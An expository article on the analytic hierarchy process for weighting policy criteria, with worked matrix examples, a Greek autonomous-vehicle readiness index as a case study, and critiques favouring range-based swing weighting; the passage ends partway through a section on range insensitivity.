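# Weighting policy criteria with the analytic hierarchy process: inconsistency, expert consensus and combined weights

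## How pairwise comparisons become policy weights

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) turns judgments of relative importance into numerical weights. The user compares the items on a list two at a time, stating which matters more and by how many times, and then calculates from all the answers one set of weights that sums to 1. The mathematician Thomas L. Saaty developed the method between 1971 and 1975 at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Companies and public bodies have since used it to evaluate suppliers, allocate resources and compare power plants. Its use in technology policy is often narrower, with a few experts deciding how much each item should count in an overall score for a country or a policy.

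People who work with such weights disagree about what the weights measure and how much the usual numerical checks establish. The disagreement is hard to follow without the arithmetic, which is simple.

### Why an overall score needs weights

Assessing a country's readiness for autonomous vehicles means combining facts that share no unit, such as what the law allows on public roads, how many patents local firms hold and how good the mobile network is. An analyst can convert each fact to a score between 0 and 1 and add the scores, but must still decide how much each one should count. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes weights as "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. Even a plain average involves weights, since it gives every item the same one.

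Equal weighting still requires a decision about whether to equalize individual measures or groups of measures. The consultancy KPMG (2019) ranked 25 countries on their readiness for autonomous vehicles, using 25 measures in four groups. The groups were policy and legislation (seven measures), technology and innovation (seven), infrastructure (six), and consumer acceptance (five). On each measure, the lowest-scoring country received 0 and the highest 1. KPMG weighted the measures equally within each group and then rescaled the groups so that all four counted the same. As a result, each consumer acceptance measure carries one twentieth of the total weight, while each policy measure carries one twenty-eighth.

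The choice of weights can change a country's rank considerably. The OECD recalculated the Technology Achievement Index, which scores countries on eight indicators, with several sets of weights. South Korea ranked fifth of 23 countries under equal weights and second under AHP weights, while the Netherlands fell from sixth to eleventh. The AHP weights put 25% on the university indicator and 21% on technology exports, compared with 12.5% each under equal weighting, and Korea outscored its nearest rivals on one or both. Finland came first under every set the OECD tried. The weights matter less for a country that scores well on almost every indicator than for one with an uneven profile.

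### What the experts do

The first step is to build a hierarchy with the goal at the top, a few categories below it, and a group of criteria under each category. A criterion is a single item on which a policy or a country receives a score. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987) illustrates this with an early case from technology policy, the Finnish parliament's decision about what type of power plant to build. The goal was the overall welfare of the nation. The three categories were the national economy; health, safety and the environment; and political factors, which included relations with the Soviet Union. The nine criteria below them included cheap electricity, unavoidable pollution and foreign trade. The options, at the bottom of the hierarchy, were a nuclear plant, a coal-fired plant or no big plant.

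Experts then compare items that share a parent in the hierarchy. They compare the three categories by their importance to the goal, and the criteria within each category by their importance to that category. For each pair, an expert judges which item is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately greater importance, 5 strong, 7 very strong and 9 extreme. Even numbers are compromises between neighbouring grades. R. W. Saaty cautions that the wording of the question can influence the answers and therefore the weights, so the goal has to be clear to everybody from the start.

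In *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Thomas Saaty (1999) traces the scale's whole numbers to the psychology of perception. In 1846 Weber found that people holding weights could tell 20 grams from 21 but not from 20.5, and that at 40 grams they needed an increase to 42. The smallest difference they noticed was a fixed percentage of the starting weight. Fechner reasoned in 1860 that, over a series of just noticeable steps, the weight must therefore grow geometrically while the sensation of heaviness grows by equal amounts. Dividing each sensation in the series by the first gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, the numbers Saaty uses for his scale.

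The expert takes the less important of the two items as the unit and estimates how many such units the other is worth, which is why the scale runs in whole steps upward from 1. This assumes, without showing, that people can sense the importance of road quality against patent counts much as they sense the weight of an object in the hand. Much of the later argument about AHP is about whether they can.

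The expert's answers go into a pairwise comparison matrix, a table whose entry in row *i*, column *j* gives how many times more important item *i* is than item *j*. The diagonal holds only 1s because it compares each item with itself. If the first item is three times as important as the second, the second must be one third as important as the first, so each answer fills two cells, one with the number and the other with its reciprocal. For *n* items, the expert therefore makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, which is three for three items and 28 for eight.

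An analyst needs only *n* − 1 pairwise judgments to set weights for *n* criteria. According to the OECD, collecting the rest makes the weights less sensitive to an error in any one judgment and lets the analyst measure how far an expert's answers conflict.

### One matrix, worked through

*BPMSG's AHP Online System* (2022), Klaus Goepel's manual for his widely used AHP software, gives the following matrix as sample output. The three criteria are labelled A, B and C here.

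| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1 | 6 |
| **C** | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1 |

The expert judged A to be 3 times as important as B and 8 times as important as C, and B to be 6 times as important as C. The simplest way to get weights is to take the geometric mean of each row of the comparison matrix, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product.

- Row A: 1 × 3 × 8 = 24, and the cube root of 24 is 2.884.
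- Row B: 1/3 × 1 × 6 = 2, and the cube root of 2 is 1.260.
- Row C: 1/8 × 1/6 × 1 = 1/48, and the cube root of 1/48 is 0.275.

The three means add up to 4.420. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.653, 0.285 and 0.062.

These weights do not reproduce what the expert said. If A is worth 3 Bs and B is worth 6 Cs, then A ought to be worth 18 Cs, yet the expert put it at 8. (An answer of 18 was not available, since the scale stops at 9.) Any two of the three judgments would produce a perfectly coherent set of weights, but each pair produces a different one:

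| Judgments used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B = 3, A to C = 8 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| A to B = 3, B to C = 6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| A to C = 8, B to C = 6 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| All three, by row geometric means | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The ratio between any two weights in the last row is the geometric mean of the corresponding ratios in the three rows above. In the final weights, A is worth 2.3 times as much as B instead of 3, B is worth 4.6 times as much as C instead of 6, and A is worth 10.5 times as much as C instead of 8. Each judgment has moved by the same factor, 1.31, so the method spreads the conflict evenly over the three answers. It cannot show which of them the expert would have changed on reflection.

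Both Saatys prescribe a different calculation, the principal eigenvector of the matrix. If true weights existed and the expert reported their ratios without error, multiplying the matrix by the column of weights would give the same column, *n* times as large. Real judgments contain conflicts, so the analyst looks for the column of positive numbers that the multiplication changes only by a common factor. For the matrix above, the answer is again 0.653, 0.285 and 0.062. The factor is 3.07 instead of 3, and analysts use the excess to compute the inconsistency ratio, which most texts call the consistency ratio. The eigenvector and the row geometric means always agree for three items, but can differ for four or more when the judgments conflict.

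### From weights to an index

A, B and C may themselves be only one category of a larger hierarchy. In that case 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06 are local weights, each a criterion's share of importance within its own category. A separate matrix, in which the experts compare the categories, supplies the category weights. Multiplying the two gives the aggregated weight, which many texts call the global weight:

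aggregated weight = local weight × category weight

If the category that holds A, B and C has a weight of 0.40, their aggregated weights are 0.26, 0.11 and 0.02. These sum to 0.40 before rounding, because multiplication divides the category's weight among them. The aggregated weights across all categories sum to 1.

The index is then a weighted sum. With weights *w* and scores *s*,

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

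Goepel continues the example with two options. The first scores 0.9 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.8 on C, and the second scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. With the weights above, the first option totals 0.587 + 0.029 + 0.050 = 0.67 and the second 0.33. If A and B exchanged weights, the first option would total 0.37 and lose. Because the weighted scores are added, a high score on one criterion can compensate for a low score on another, at a rate set by the weights. The first option's low score on B has little effect on its ranking here because B has less than half the weight of A.

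### The Greek readiness index

The running example is a study of Greece that uses all these steps. In *Assessing the Readiness of Greece for Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, Mylonas, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how prepared the country was and identify where its government should concentrate. KPMG had left Greece out of both its earlier index of 25 countries and its *2020 Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index* (2020), which expanded to 30 countries and 28 measures.

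Mylonas and colleagues kept KPMG's four categories and most of its measures. They merged some that overlapped, such as 4G coverage and the quality of mobile internet, and added others from studies of road infrastructure and state-level planning. They proposed one criterion themselves, the average value of vehicles, arguing that the price of self-driving cars will be a major barrier to buyers. This gave them 27 criteria: seven for policy and legislation, six for technology and innovation, eight for infrastructure and six for consumer acceptance.

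Mylonas and colleagues replaced KPMG's equal weights with AHP weights, using a spreadsheet tool by Goepel. The experts were the paper's five authors, all from the same transport research institute in Thessaloniki. They held five AHP sessions, one for the criteria in each of the four categories and one for the categories themselves. A full set of comparisons requires 21 + 15 + 28 + 15 + 6 = 85 judgments per person. A practical reason for using a hierarchy is that comparing all 27 criteria in a single matrix would have required 351.

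Technology and innovation received the largest category weight, 0.408, followed by policy and legislation (0.236), consumer acceptance (0.201) and infrastructure (0.155). (The paper's text gives the first figure as 40.2%, but only the 0.408 in its table makes the four sum to 1.) Within technology and innovation, industry investment in autonomous vehicles had a local weight of 0.299, so its aggregated weight is 0.299 × 0.408 = 0.122, the highest of all 27 criteria. The next two criteria are in the same category: the availability of the latest technology and the capacity for innovation, which form a single criterion (0.082), and the number of non-governmental organisations active in the field (0.075). At the low end, logistics infrastructure has an aggregated weight of 0.009, about a thirteenth of the weight on investment.

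The category weights strongly affect this ordering. Within infrastructure, the experts gave the readiness of the country's technology infrastructure for change a local weight of 0.255. This is higher than the 0.202 they gave the availability of the latest technology within technology and innovation. But multiplying each local weight by its category weight gives the infrastructure criterion an aggregated weight of 0.040, less than half the technology criterion's 0.082.

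The authors scored Greece directly on each criterion instead of using pairwise comparisons. R. W. Saaty calls this absolute measurement or scoring. The grades were very low (0), low (0.25), moderate (0.50), high (0.75) and very high (1). Many are based on Greece's place in an international ranking, and these are consistent with dividing each ranking into fifths. Greece was 54th of 136 countries for its government's readiness for change, just inside the top 40%, and scored 0.75. It was 57th of 140 for consumers' adoption of technology, just outside the top 40%, and scored 0.50. Other grades are based on searches. Industry investment, the criterion with the greatest weight, scored 0 because a business database listed no relevant company based in Greece or owned by Greek interests.

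Mylonas and colleagues dropped four criteria because they found no adequate official source for them: the organised promotion of autonomous vehicles, roadside communication, the sharing of construction plans, and the clarity of road markings and signs. These held about 8% of the total weight. They redistributed this weight among the remaining criteria in the same category, so the category weights did not change. In infrastructure, which lost three of its eight criteria, the weights of the other five each grew by about 45%. All four dropped criteria were additions to KPMG's list, so the 23 criteria on which Greece has a score are closer to that list than the 27 that the experts weighted.

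| Category | Criteria weighted | Criteria scored | Category weight | Greece's result | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and legislation | 7 | 6 | 0.236 | 43% | 0.101 |
| Technology and innovation | 6 | 6 | 0.408 | 12% | 0.048 |
| Infrastructure | 8 | 5 | 0.155 | 52% | 0.080 |
| Consumer acceptance | 6 | 6 | 0.201 | 46% | 0.093 |
| All | 27 | 23 | 1.000 | 32% | 0.322 |

Greece's readiness index is 32% of the maximum. On the five-grade scale this is nearer to 0.25 than to 0.50, and the paper calls it a "low" level of readiness. Greece gets between 43% and 52% of the possible score in three categories, but only 12% in technology and innovation, where no criterion is graded above "low". That category has the largest weight, 0.408, and accounts for 0.36 of the 0.68 by which Greece falls short of a perfect score. On this basis, the paper advises policymakers to promote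 the creation of companies in the field, partnerships with foreign firms and investment. Both the "low" label and the emphasis of the advice therefore depend partly on the category's weight, as well as on Greece's scores.

Mylonas and colleagues defend their weights on three grounds, the first of which is agreement among the experts. Goepel's tool reports a consensus rate, an entropy-based measure, from 0% to 100%, of how much the experts' weight distributions overlap. The rate was 78.5% for the comparison of categories. For the criteria, it was 86.4% in policy and legislation, 92.9% in technology and innovation, 91.8% in infrastructure and 86.6% in consumer acceptance. All five rates exceed the 75% that Mylonas and colleagues treat as acceptable. They single out the 92.9% as "near perfect" because technology and innovation has the greatest weight of the four categories.

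Their second reason is the consistency of the comparisons. The inconsistency ratio divides a matrix's measured inconsistency by the average for random matrices of the same size. The paper reports a single upper limit for all five sessions, with the ratio under 10% in each.

The third concerns the multiplication. Each category's weight is divided among its criteria, and the authors acknowledge that their aggregated weights don't account for differences in the number of criteria per category. They did not adjust for size by multiplying each category weight by its number of criteria and rescaling. They consider this simplification acceptable because the categories are close in size, ranging from six to eight criteria with an average of 6.75. All three defences are tested separately below, after three accounts of what the weights are supposed to mean.

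## The case for ratio judgments of importance

AHP rests on the view that an expert who calls one criterion three times as important as another is making a measurement. The measurement may be rough, but it has the same form as saying that one stone weighs three times as much as another. Such measurements use a ratio scale, on which ratios stay the same whatever the unit. An analyst may therefore multiply and add the numbers, as Mylonas and colleagues do with their weights.

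Many people deny that feelings or priorities have ratios. In *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, Thomas Saaty (2013) quotes two of them, Lawrence LeShan and Henry Margenau, who accept that a person can feel angrier today than yesterday but not three and a half times angrier. Saaty replies that people compare such things all the time and have no better method. Importance has no standard unit and changes from one decision to the next, so people have to rely on their own judgment to measure it. Even lengths can be compared directly, without a unit. Saaty also quotes the mathematician Henri Lebesgue, who pointed out that measuring against a standard saves effort when someone has a hundred lengths to compare.

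Standard units do not remove the need for judgment. Saaty (1990) observes in *How to make a decision* that ten dollars and a hundred dollars are almost equally useless as a down payment on a Mercedes, while a hundred dollars is about ten times as useful for buying groceries. An analyst who rescales patent counts linearly from 0 to 1 also makes a judgment about how usefulness changes with quantity, often without noticing.

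Saaty's harshest criticism is of the informal alternative, in which people assign whatever numbers they like under each criterion and then rescale them to look comparable. If only the order of the numbers is meaningful, someone can choose them carefully so that an option wins overall because it leads on a single minor criterion. Ratio judgments are meant to prevent this.

### The assumptions

Saaty's theory starts from four axioms. The simplest is reciprocity, the rule that lets each answer fill two cells of the matrix.

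Homogeneity restricts comparisons to items of similar magnitude. Saaty writes that nobody can usefully compare a football with Mount Everest for size, and the ratio would exceed the 1 to 9 scale. Users have to sort very unequal items into groups and link the groups through a shared item. Peniwati describes this procedure in detail in *Misuses of Clustering and Absolute Scales of Measurement*.

The third axiom is independence. In the words of Saaty (1991), in *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, the elements of a level are independent of "those in succeeding levels". The importance of a category must not depend on which criteria happen to sit under it, and the importance of a criterion must not depend on which countries the analyst is scoring. (Critics reply that adding an option can still reverse the ranking of the others.)

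The last axiom, expectations, requires the hierarchy to represent the problem as the decision maker sees it. Peniwati illustrates how much freedom this allows with a choice between two ways to cross a river. A ferry would earn $10 million and cost $5 million, while a tunnel would earn $90 million and cost $65 million. The ferry earns more per dollar spent, but the tunnel earns more in total. Peniwati accepts both analyses as valid uses of AHP because they serve different goals.

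Saaty dismisses rivals who build axioms for their own methods with the remark that "axioms are assumptions not proofs". The same is true of these four axioms. They set the conditions under which the arithmetic is legitimate, but whether an expert's judgments meet those conditions is an empirical question in each application.

### From exact ratios to the eigenvector

The mathematical argument, which Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, first set out in full, begins with a case in which the answer is known. Take *n* stones with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and fill a matrix *A* with their exact ratios, so that the entry in row *i*, column *j* is *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ. Now multiply row *i* by the column of weights:

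(*w*ᵢ/*w*₁)*w*₁ + (*w*ᵢ/*w*₂)*w*₂ + … + (*w*ᵢ/*w*ₙ)*w*ₙ = *n**w*ᵢ

Every term equals *w*ᵢ and there are *n* of them. The same holds for each row, so

*Aw* = *nw*

The vector *w* is an eigenvector of *A* with eigenvalue *n*, so someone who had only the matrix could recover the weights by solving *Aw* = *nw*. The solution is unique apart from the choice of unit, because every row of *A* is a multiple of the first. Such a matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals the sum of the diagonal, *n*.

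Real judgments contain errors, and then no column of weights satisfies *Aw* = *nw*. Saaty replaces it with

*Aw* = λmax *w*

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of judgments. A theorem that Oskar Perron proved in 1907 guarantees that a matrix of positive numbers has such an eigenvalue and that the matching weights are all positive. Small errors in the entries cause only small changes in λmax and *w*, so a nearly consistent expert gets weights close to those of a consistent one.

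It is also easy to see why λmax can never fall below *n*. Let *e*ᵢⱼ be the factor by which the judgment on items *i* and *j* departs from the ratio of their final weights. Dividing each row of the equation by its own weight and adding the rows gives

*n*λmax = *n* + the sum, over all pairs, of (*e*ᵢⱼ + 1/*e*ᵢⱼ)

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1. With *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the right-hand side is at least *n*², so λmax is at least *n*, and it equals *n* only if every judgment matches the ratio of the weights exactly. In the three-criterion example above, each judgment differed from that ratio by a factor of 1.31. Since 1.31 + 1/1.31 is 2.07, this gives the λmax of 3.07 stated earlier.

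These properties give no reason to prefer the eigenvector to the sum or geometric mean of each row. Both alternatives also recover the exact weights from exact ratios, and both change only slightly when the errors are small. Williams and Crawford (1980) made this objection in *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, a study for the US Air Force.

Saaty also argues from indirect dominance. In the example, the expert directly judged A to be 8 times as important as C, but the route through B, which multiplies the ratio of A to B by the ratio of B to C, gives 18 times. Squaring the matrix adds up these products over all two-step routes, and higher powers do the same for longer routes. Each item's row total, as a share of the sum of all row totals, then measures how strongly the item dominates the others over routes of that length.

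| Length of route | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.582 | 0.356 | 0.063 |
| Two steps | 0.657 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
| Three steps | 0.654 | 0.284 | 0.062 |
| Limit (the eigenvector) | 0.653 | 0.285 | 0.062 |

Saaty proves that dominance averaged over routes of all lengths converges on the principal eigenvector. He concludes that, if a method allows inconsistency, dominance is the right basis for the weights and "no other method qualifies". The theorem is sound, but the premise that dominance should count along routes of every length is harder to defend, because a ten-step route adds no information to the original judgments and compounds any errors in them.

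### The geometric mean as a rival

Williams and Crawford treat the problem as one of statistical estimation. They suppose that each judgment is a true ratio multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences and multiplied errors into added ones, and the natural estimate is then the set of weights with the smallest sum of squared misses:

minimise the sum, over all pairs, of (ln *a*ᵢⱼ − ln *w*ᵢ + ln *w*ⱼ)²

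where *a*ᵢⱼ is the expert's judgment. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero makes ln *w*ᵢ the plain average of the logarithms in row *i*, apart from a constant common to all the weights. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the row. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution with the same spread, these are also the weights that make the observed judgments most probable.

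The model quantifies how much redundant comparisons reduce error by averaging it out. If the logarithm of a single judgment has error variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio between two final weights has variance 2σ²/*n*. For the eight infrastructure criteria in the Greek study, an expert's 28 judgments would therefore halve the typical error of one direct comparison. This requires the errors to be independent. If an expert overrates road quality in all seven comparisons that involve it, its weight will be too high, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all seven share.

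For three items, the eigenvector and geometric mean methods must agree. Let the judgments be *a* (first against second), *b* (first against third) and *c* (second against third). The row geometric means are the cube roots of *ab*, *c*/*a* and 1/(*bc*). Let *t* be the cube root of *ac*/*b*, which measures how far the indirect comparison of the first and third items departs from the direct one. Multiplying the matrix by the vector of geometric means scales every entry by the same factor, 1 + *t* + 1/*t*, so the vector is an eigenvector. Because its entries are all positive, it must be the principal eigenvector. With four or more items, there can be several different discrepancies between direct and indirect comparisons, and no single *t* describes them all.

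Williams and Crawford's best argument against the eigenvector is that its weights can change if an expert reports how many times *less* important each item is, instead of how many times more. The answers contain the same information, so the weights should stay the same, as they always do with row geometric means. In one of their examples, a car buyer compares five makes for status and gives some badly conflicting answers: make M has 4 times the status of make C, and C has 7 times the status of make D, yet M has only 6 times the status of D. The eigenvector gives M a weight of 0.524, but reversing every comparison, solving again and converting back gives 0.542. The geometric mean gives 0.531 both ways.

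They also ran simulations, in which they started from known weights for 5, 7 or 10 items, introduced random errors into the ratios and compared the two methods over 1,000 trials for each setting. With small errors the results were almost identical. With large errors the geometric mean came closer to the original weights, and this also held for an error distribution other than the lognormal. Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, repeated the conclusion that the geometric mean is statistically preferable. Saaty answers that computers have made its simpler arithmetic irrelevant, and points to a counterexample in which a rival method reverses a ranking. In 1977 he had acknowledged that the eigenvector may not preserve the order of the expert's ratios, and Bana e Costa and Vansnick later based a critique on this weakness.

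The geometric mean seems to have the stronger case, but the choice of method makes little difference in practice. When Williams and Crawford worked through the car buyer's decision, the favourite scored 0.370 by one method and 0.371 by the other, and the five cars ranked in the same order. Both sides also assume that the expert's answers approximate some underlying set of true ratios.

### Tests against known quantities

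Saaty held that the best argument for a scale is that it can reproduce results already known from another source. The 1977 paper reports several such tests, in which people compared six cities by distance from Philadelphia, four identical objects by brightness at different distances from a lamp, seven countries by wealth, and five household objects by weight after lifting them. The table compares the estimated shares with the true ones. The true shares for brightness come from the inverse square law, and those for wealth come from 1972 gross national product (GNP).

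| Exercise | Largest item: true, estimated | Largest relative miss: true, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Tokyo: 0.361, 0.397 | Montreal: 0.019, 0.027 |
| Brightness, first trial | Nearest object: 0.61, 0.61 | Farthest object: 0.06, 0.05 |
| Wealth | United States: 0.413, 0.429 | China: 0.043, 0.021 |
| Weight | Typewriter: 0.39, 0.40 | Radio: 0.10, 0.09; large case: 0.20, 0.18 |

These are good results for such crude inputs. For the lifted objects, Saaty reports a root mean square error of 0.0158, which he describes as less than 2%. But the average share is 0.2, so the typical error is about 8% of the average share. In the first three exercises, the largest relative errors are on small items. If the same is true of policy weights, the ratio between two minor criteria is less reliable than the ratio between two major ones.

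The wealth exercise shows most clearly what redundant comparisons can do. The direct judgment put the wealth of the United States at 4 times that of the Soviet Union, when the true ratio was 1.84. The other comparisons brought the ratio of the final weights down to 1.86. But they made the estimate for China worse. The direct judgment of 9 to 1 in favour of the United States was close to the true ratio of 9.7, while the final weights gave a ratio of 20.

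Saaty's examples do not show that pairwise comparison works better than asking for the numbers directly. Saaty himself remarked in the 1977 paper that a good judge gets good results with any scale, including direct estimation. Abastante, Corrente and colleagues (2017), in *Using a New Parsimonious AHP Methodology Combined with the Choquet Integral*, tested this on 98 economics and business students, who estimated the areas of ten geometric figures. One group compared all ten figures in pairs, which took 45 judgments per student. The other group was told that the first figure had an area of 1 and estimated the areas directly. These students also compared five of the figures in pairs, which the researchers used to correct the direct estimates.

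| Method | Mean squared error, all students | Standard deviation | Mean squared error, inconsistency ratio below 10% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AHP | 11.28 | 7.66 | 10.72 | 6.84 |
| Direct estimates | 6.80 | 21.50 | 6.89 | 24.05 |
| Direct estimates, corrected by AHP | 10.17 | 10.60 | 6.61 | 4.81 |

Full AHP had a much larger average error, but its errors varied less. The errors in the direct estimates had a standard deviation three times their mean, which implies that a few students were wildly wrong while most did much better than the average. Comparing everything in pairs seems to have prevented the wild errors but made the typical result worse. Among students with consistent answers, the mixed procedure did best, but that comparison leaves out 12 members of the mixed-procedure group, and consistent students may be more careful ones. Abastante and colleagues took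 the result as support for using a few paired comparisons to correct direct ratings. It gives much weaker support for the full set of comparisons that Mylonas and colleagues asked of their experts.

### From distances to importance

Each of these exercises has a right answer. Tokyo is 7,449 miles from Philadelphia, so the error in an estimate of that distance can be measured. No comparable figure exists for the importance of technology and innovation to a country's readiness for autonomous vehicles.

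Defenders answer that this is why the physical tests matter. People learn to trust an instrument by checking its readings where they can, and then rely on it where they can't. Saaty adds that the quality of the result depends on the judge's experience. He expected comparisons of brightness to be more precise than comparisons of weight, because people compare brightness by eye all the time but rarely compare weights by hand. On this account, an expert with twenty years of work on transport policy would have a trained sense of what matters in it.

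The analogy has a gap, because perfectly consistent judgments can still give distorted weights. The psychologist S. S. Stevens had found that people's judgments of sensations often follow the true ratios raised to some power, from about 0.3 for loudness to 4 for electric shocks. Saaty proves that a person who does this consistently produces a consistent matrix, and that the eigenvector then gives the true weights raised to the same power. Measuring with a ruler would reveal this distortion in judgments of length or area. For importance, Saaty writes only that when judgments come from knowledge instead of the senses, "one would expect the power to be equal to unity".

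That expectation carries a lot of weight. The Greek experts' category weights would look quite different if their stated ratios were the squares, or the square roots, of the ratios they really had in mind:

| Category | Published weight | Implied weight if experts stated squares | Implied weight if experts stated square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and innovation | 0.408 | 0.325 | 0.581 |
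| Policy and legislation | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0.194 |
| Consumer acceptance | 0.201 | 0.228 | 0.141 |
| Infrastructure | 0.155 | 0.200 | 0.084 |

The order of the categories stays the same, but the weight of technology and innovation could be anywhere from a third of the total to well over half. With these category weights and no other change, Greece's index would be 35% or 26% instead of 32%. There is no evidence that the experts distorted their answers in either way, but their matrices provide no evidence against it.

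Saaty also offers a more pragmatic defence. The 1977 paper accepts that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, and says that validating a scale in practice depends on statistical measures, intuition and whether the results are useful. It reports that in more than 30 applications people were generally very content with the process and the outcome. Yet the 1990 paper rejects participants' satisfaction as a standard, arguing that a group pleased with one set of numbers might be equally pleased with a contradictory set.

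In Saaty's best-known example, a family compares three houses on eight criteria. In the 1990 paper, house A scores 0.396, house B 0.341 and house C 0.263, and the family buys A, even though it is the worst on financing, the criterion with the greatest weight. The 2013 paper presents the same three houses as a hypothetical case, in which B scores highest, with 0.369 against 0.345 for A. A survey of the houses could not show which ranking is right, because both depend on what the family wants.

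A defender can accept this and still reasonably hold that AHP is the most orderly way to find out what the family wants. But the judgments then serve a different purpose from estimates of distance. A person who says that Tokyo is three times as far away as San Francisco knows what would make the statement false, but an expert who says that industry investment is three times as important as the number of active non-governmental organisations does not, since the usual AHP question specifies neither an amount of investment nor a number of organisations.

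## The case that weights need stated ranges

Many decision analysts consider the usual AHP question incomplete for this reason. They follow the theory of weighted sums set out in Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In that theory, a weight is an exchange rate between criteria, based on how much of one a person would give up for a gain on another. People can't give that rate without knowing the size of the gain, so "How important is A compared with B?" has no definite answer unless the question includes the ranges of A and B.

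Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, describes a job seeker who says that a high salary is the most important goal, yet would not take an otherwise worse job for an extra ten Finnish marks. These preferences are consistent, because salary can matter a great deal in general and still deserve almost no weight in a choice between jobs that pay nearly the same.

### Weights as exchange rates

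In a weighted sum, each criterion's score runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. If the score rises in a straight line between them, then

index points added by one unit = weight ÷ (best level − worst level)

One of the Greek criteria is the market share of electric cars, with an aggregated weight of 0.091 × 0.408 = 0.037. Mylonas and colleagues gave Greece a 0 because its share was "significantly lower than 10%", but did not state what share would earn a 1. The two ranges below are hypothetical. The last column compares electric cars with industry investment, where a one-grade rise from "very low" to "low" adds 0.0305 to the index.

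| Invented range for electric-car share | Added to the index by one percentage point | Percentage points that equal one grade of industry investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 80% | 0.0005 | 66 |
| 0% to 20% | 0.0019 | 16 |

The experts' verbal judgment of importance is the same in both rows, but the exchange rate differs by a factor of four. A minister deciding between subsidies for electric cars and incentives for investors would therefore want to know which row applies. The overall label is less sensitive, because even a full score on electric cars would raise Greece's index only from 0.32 to 0.36, still closer to "low" than to "moderate".

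The problem is sharper for other criteria in the same category. Greece scored 0.25 for patents because a search found one relevant patent, which adds 0.009 to the index. If the scale were linear from zero, four patents would earn a full score, which the authors can hardly have intended. The scale must flatten somewhere, but a reader can't tell how much a second patent, or a twentieth, would add to the score.

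Two experts who imagine different top levels for electric cars can give identical answers while disagreeing about what a percentage point is worth. This can happen even if, as a defender of AHP could argue, experts know their field and have sensible ranges in mind. People answer general questions about importance readily, as Pöyhönen notes, so they must attach some meaning to them. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, suggest that when people ignore the ranges, their weights can express general values or attitudes instead of trade-offs. A survey of attitudes might be useful to a ministry, but the weighted sum uses the numbers as exchange rates, whatever the experts meant by them.

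Besides requiring stated ranges, the theory allows weighted scores to be added up only if the criteria are preferentially independent, meaning that a person's trade-offs among some criteria do not depend on the levels of the rest. This is doubtful for autonomous vehicles, since good roadside communication may be worth little in a country whose law keeps driverless cars off the road. Pöyhönen admits that the condition often fails and that analysts mostly don't check it, so decision analysts can't claim always to meet their own standard.

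### Swing weighting

To fix this, decision analysts most often propose swing weighting, which includes the ranges in the question. The ranges and points in this example are again invented.

1. The analyst states the worst and best level of every criterion. Here, annual industry investment runs from nothing to €500 million, the market share of electric cars from 0% to 80%, and the number of patents from 0 to 200.
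2. The expert imagines a country at the worst level on all of them and chooses the one criterion to move first to its best level. The expert chooses investment, and that swing gets 100 points.
3. The expert chooses the next most valuable swing and gives it points in proportion to the first. Electric cars get 60.
4. The expert continues until every criterion has points. Patents get 40.
5. The analyst divides each number by the total, 200. The swing weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

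Now suppose the analyst shortens the range for electric cars to 0% to 20%. If every percentage point is equally valuable, the new swing is worth a quarter of the old one, or 15 points. The weights become 0.65 for investment, 0.10 for electric cars and 0.26 for patents (they sum to 1.01 because of rounding). The weight on electric cars has fallen by two thirds, but the expert's preferences have not changed, since one percentage point of market share is still worth €3.75 million of investment.

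An analyst can check such numbers with the trade-off method, in which an expert compares two imaginary countries that differ on only two criteria. Under the first set of weights, a country with no investment and an 80% share of electric cars is exactly as ready as one with €300 million of investment and no electric cars. If the expert disagrees, either the points or the assumption of a straight-line scale needs revising. In a full trade-off procedure, the expert adjusts one level until the two countries seem equally ready, and the analyst solves the resulting equations for the weights.

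AHP users could adopt stated ranges without giving up pairwise comparison. In *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Salo and Hämäläinen (1996) argue that a ratio judgment should compare differences in value between actual options, and that AHP becomes a form of value measurement once the questions are worded this way. An expert would then judge how many times more valuable it is to raise investment from nothing to €500 million than to raise the electric-car share from 0% to 20%. Salo and Hämäläinen leave open how far people's answers to the standard AHP question already fit this interpretation.

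Categories are harder to weight than single criteria. To compare technology and innovation with infrastructure, an expert has to imagine all six criteria in the first category moving from worst to best, and weigh that against the same change in all eight criteria in the second. Marttunen and colleagues recommend working from the bottom of the hierarchy up, because people who have already weighted the criteria better understand what a category's range contains.

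### How people respond to ranges

Stating a range helps only if people take it into account when they set weights. Marttunen and colleagues describe a choice in which a new option widens the gap between the lowest and highest cost from €100,000 to €500,000. If cost started with a weight of 0.20 and every euro counts the same, its weight should rise to 0.56. In experiments, people typically adjust their weights less than they should, a pattern known as range insensitivity.

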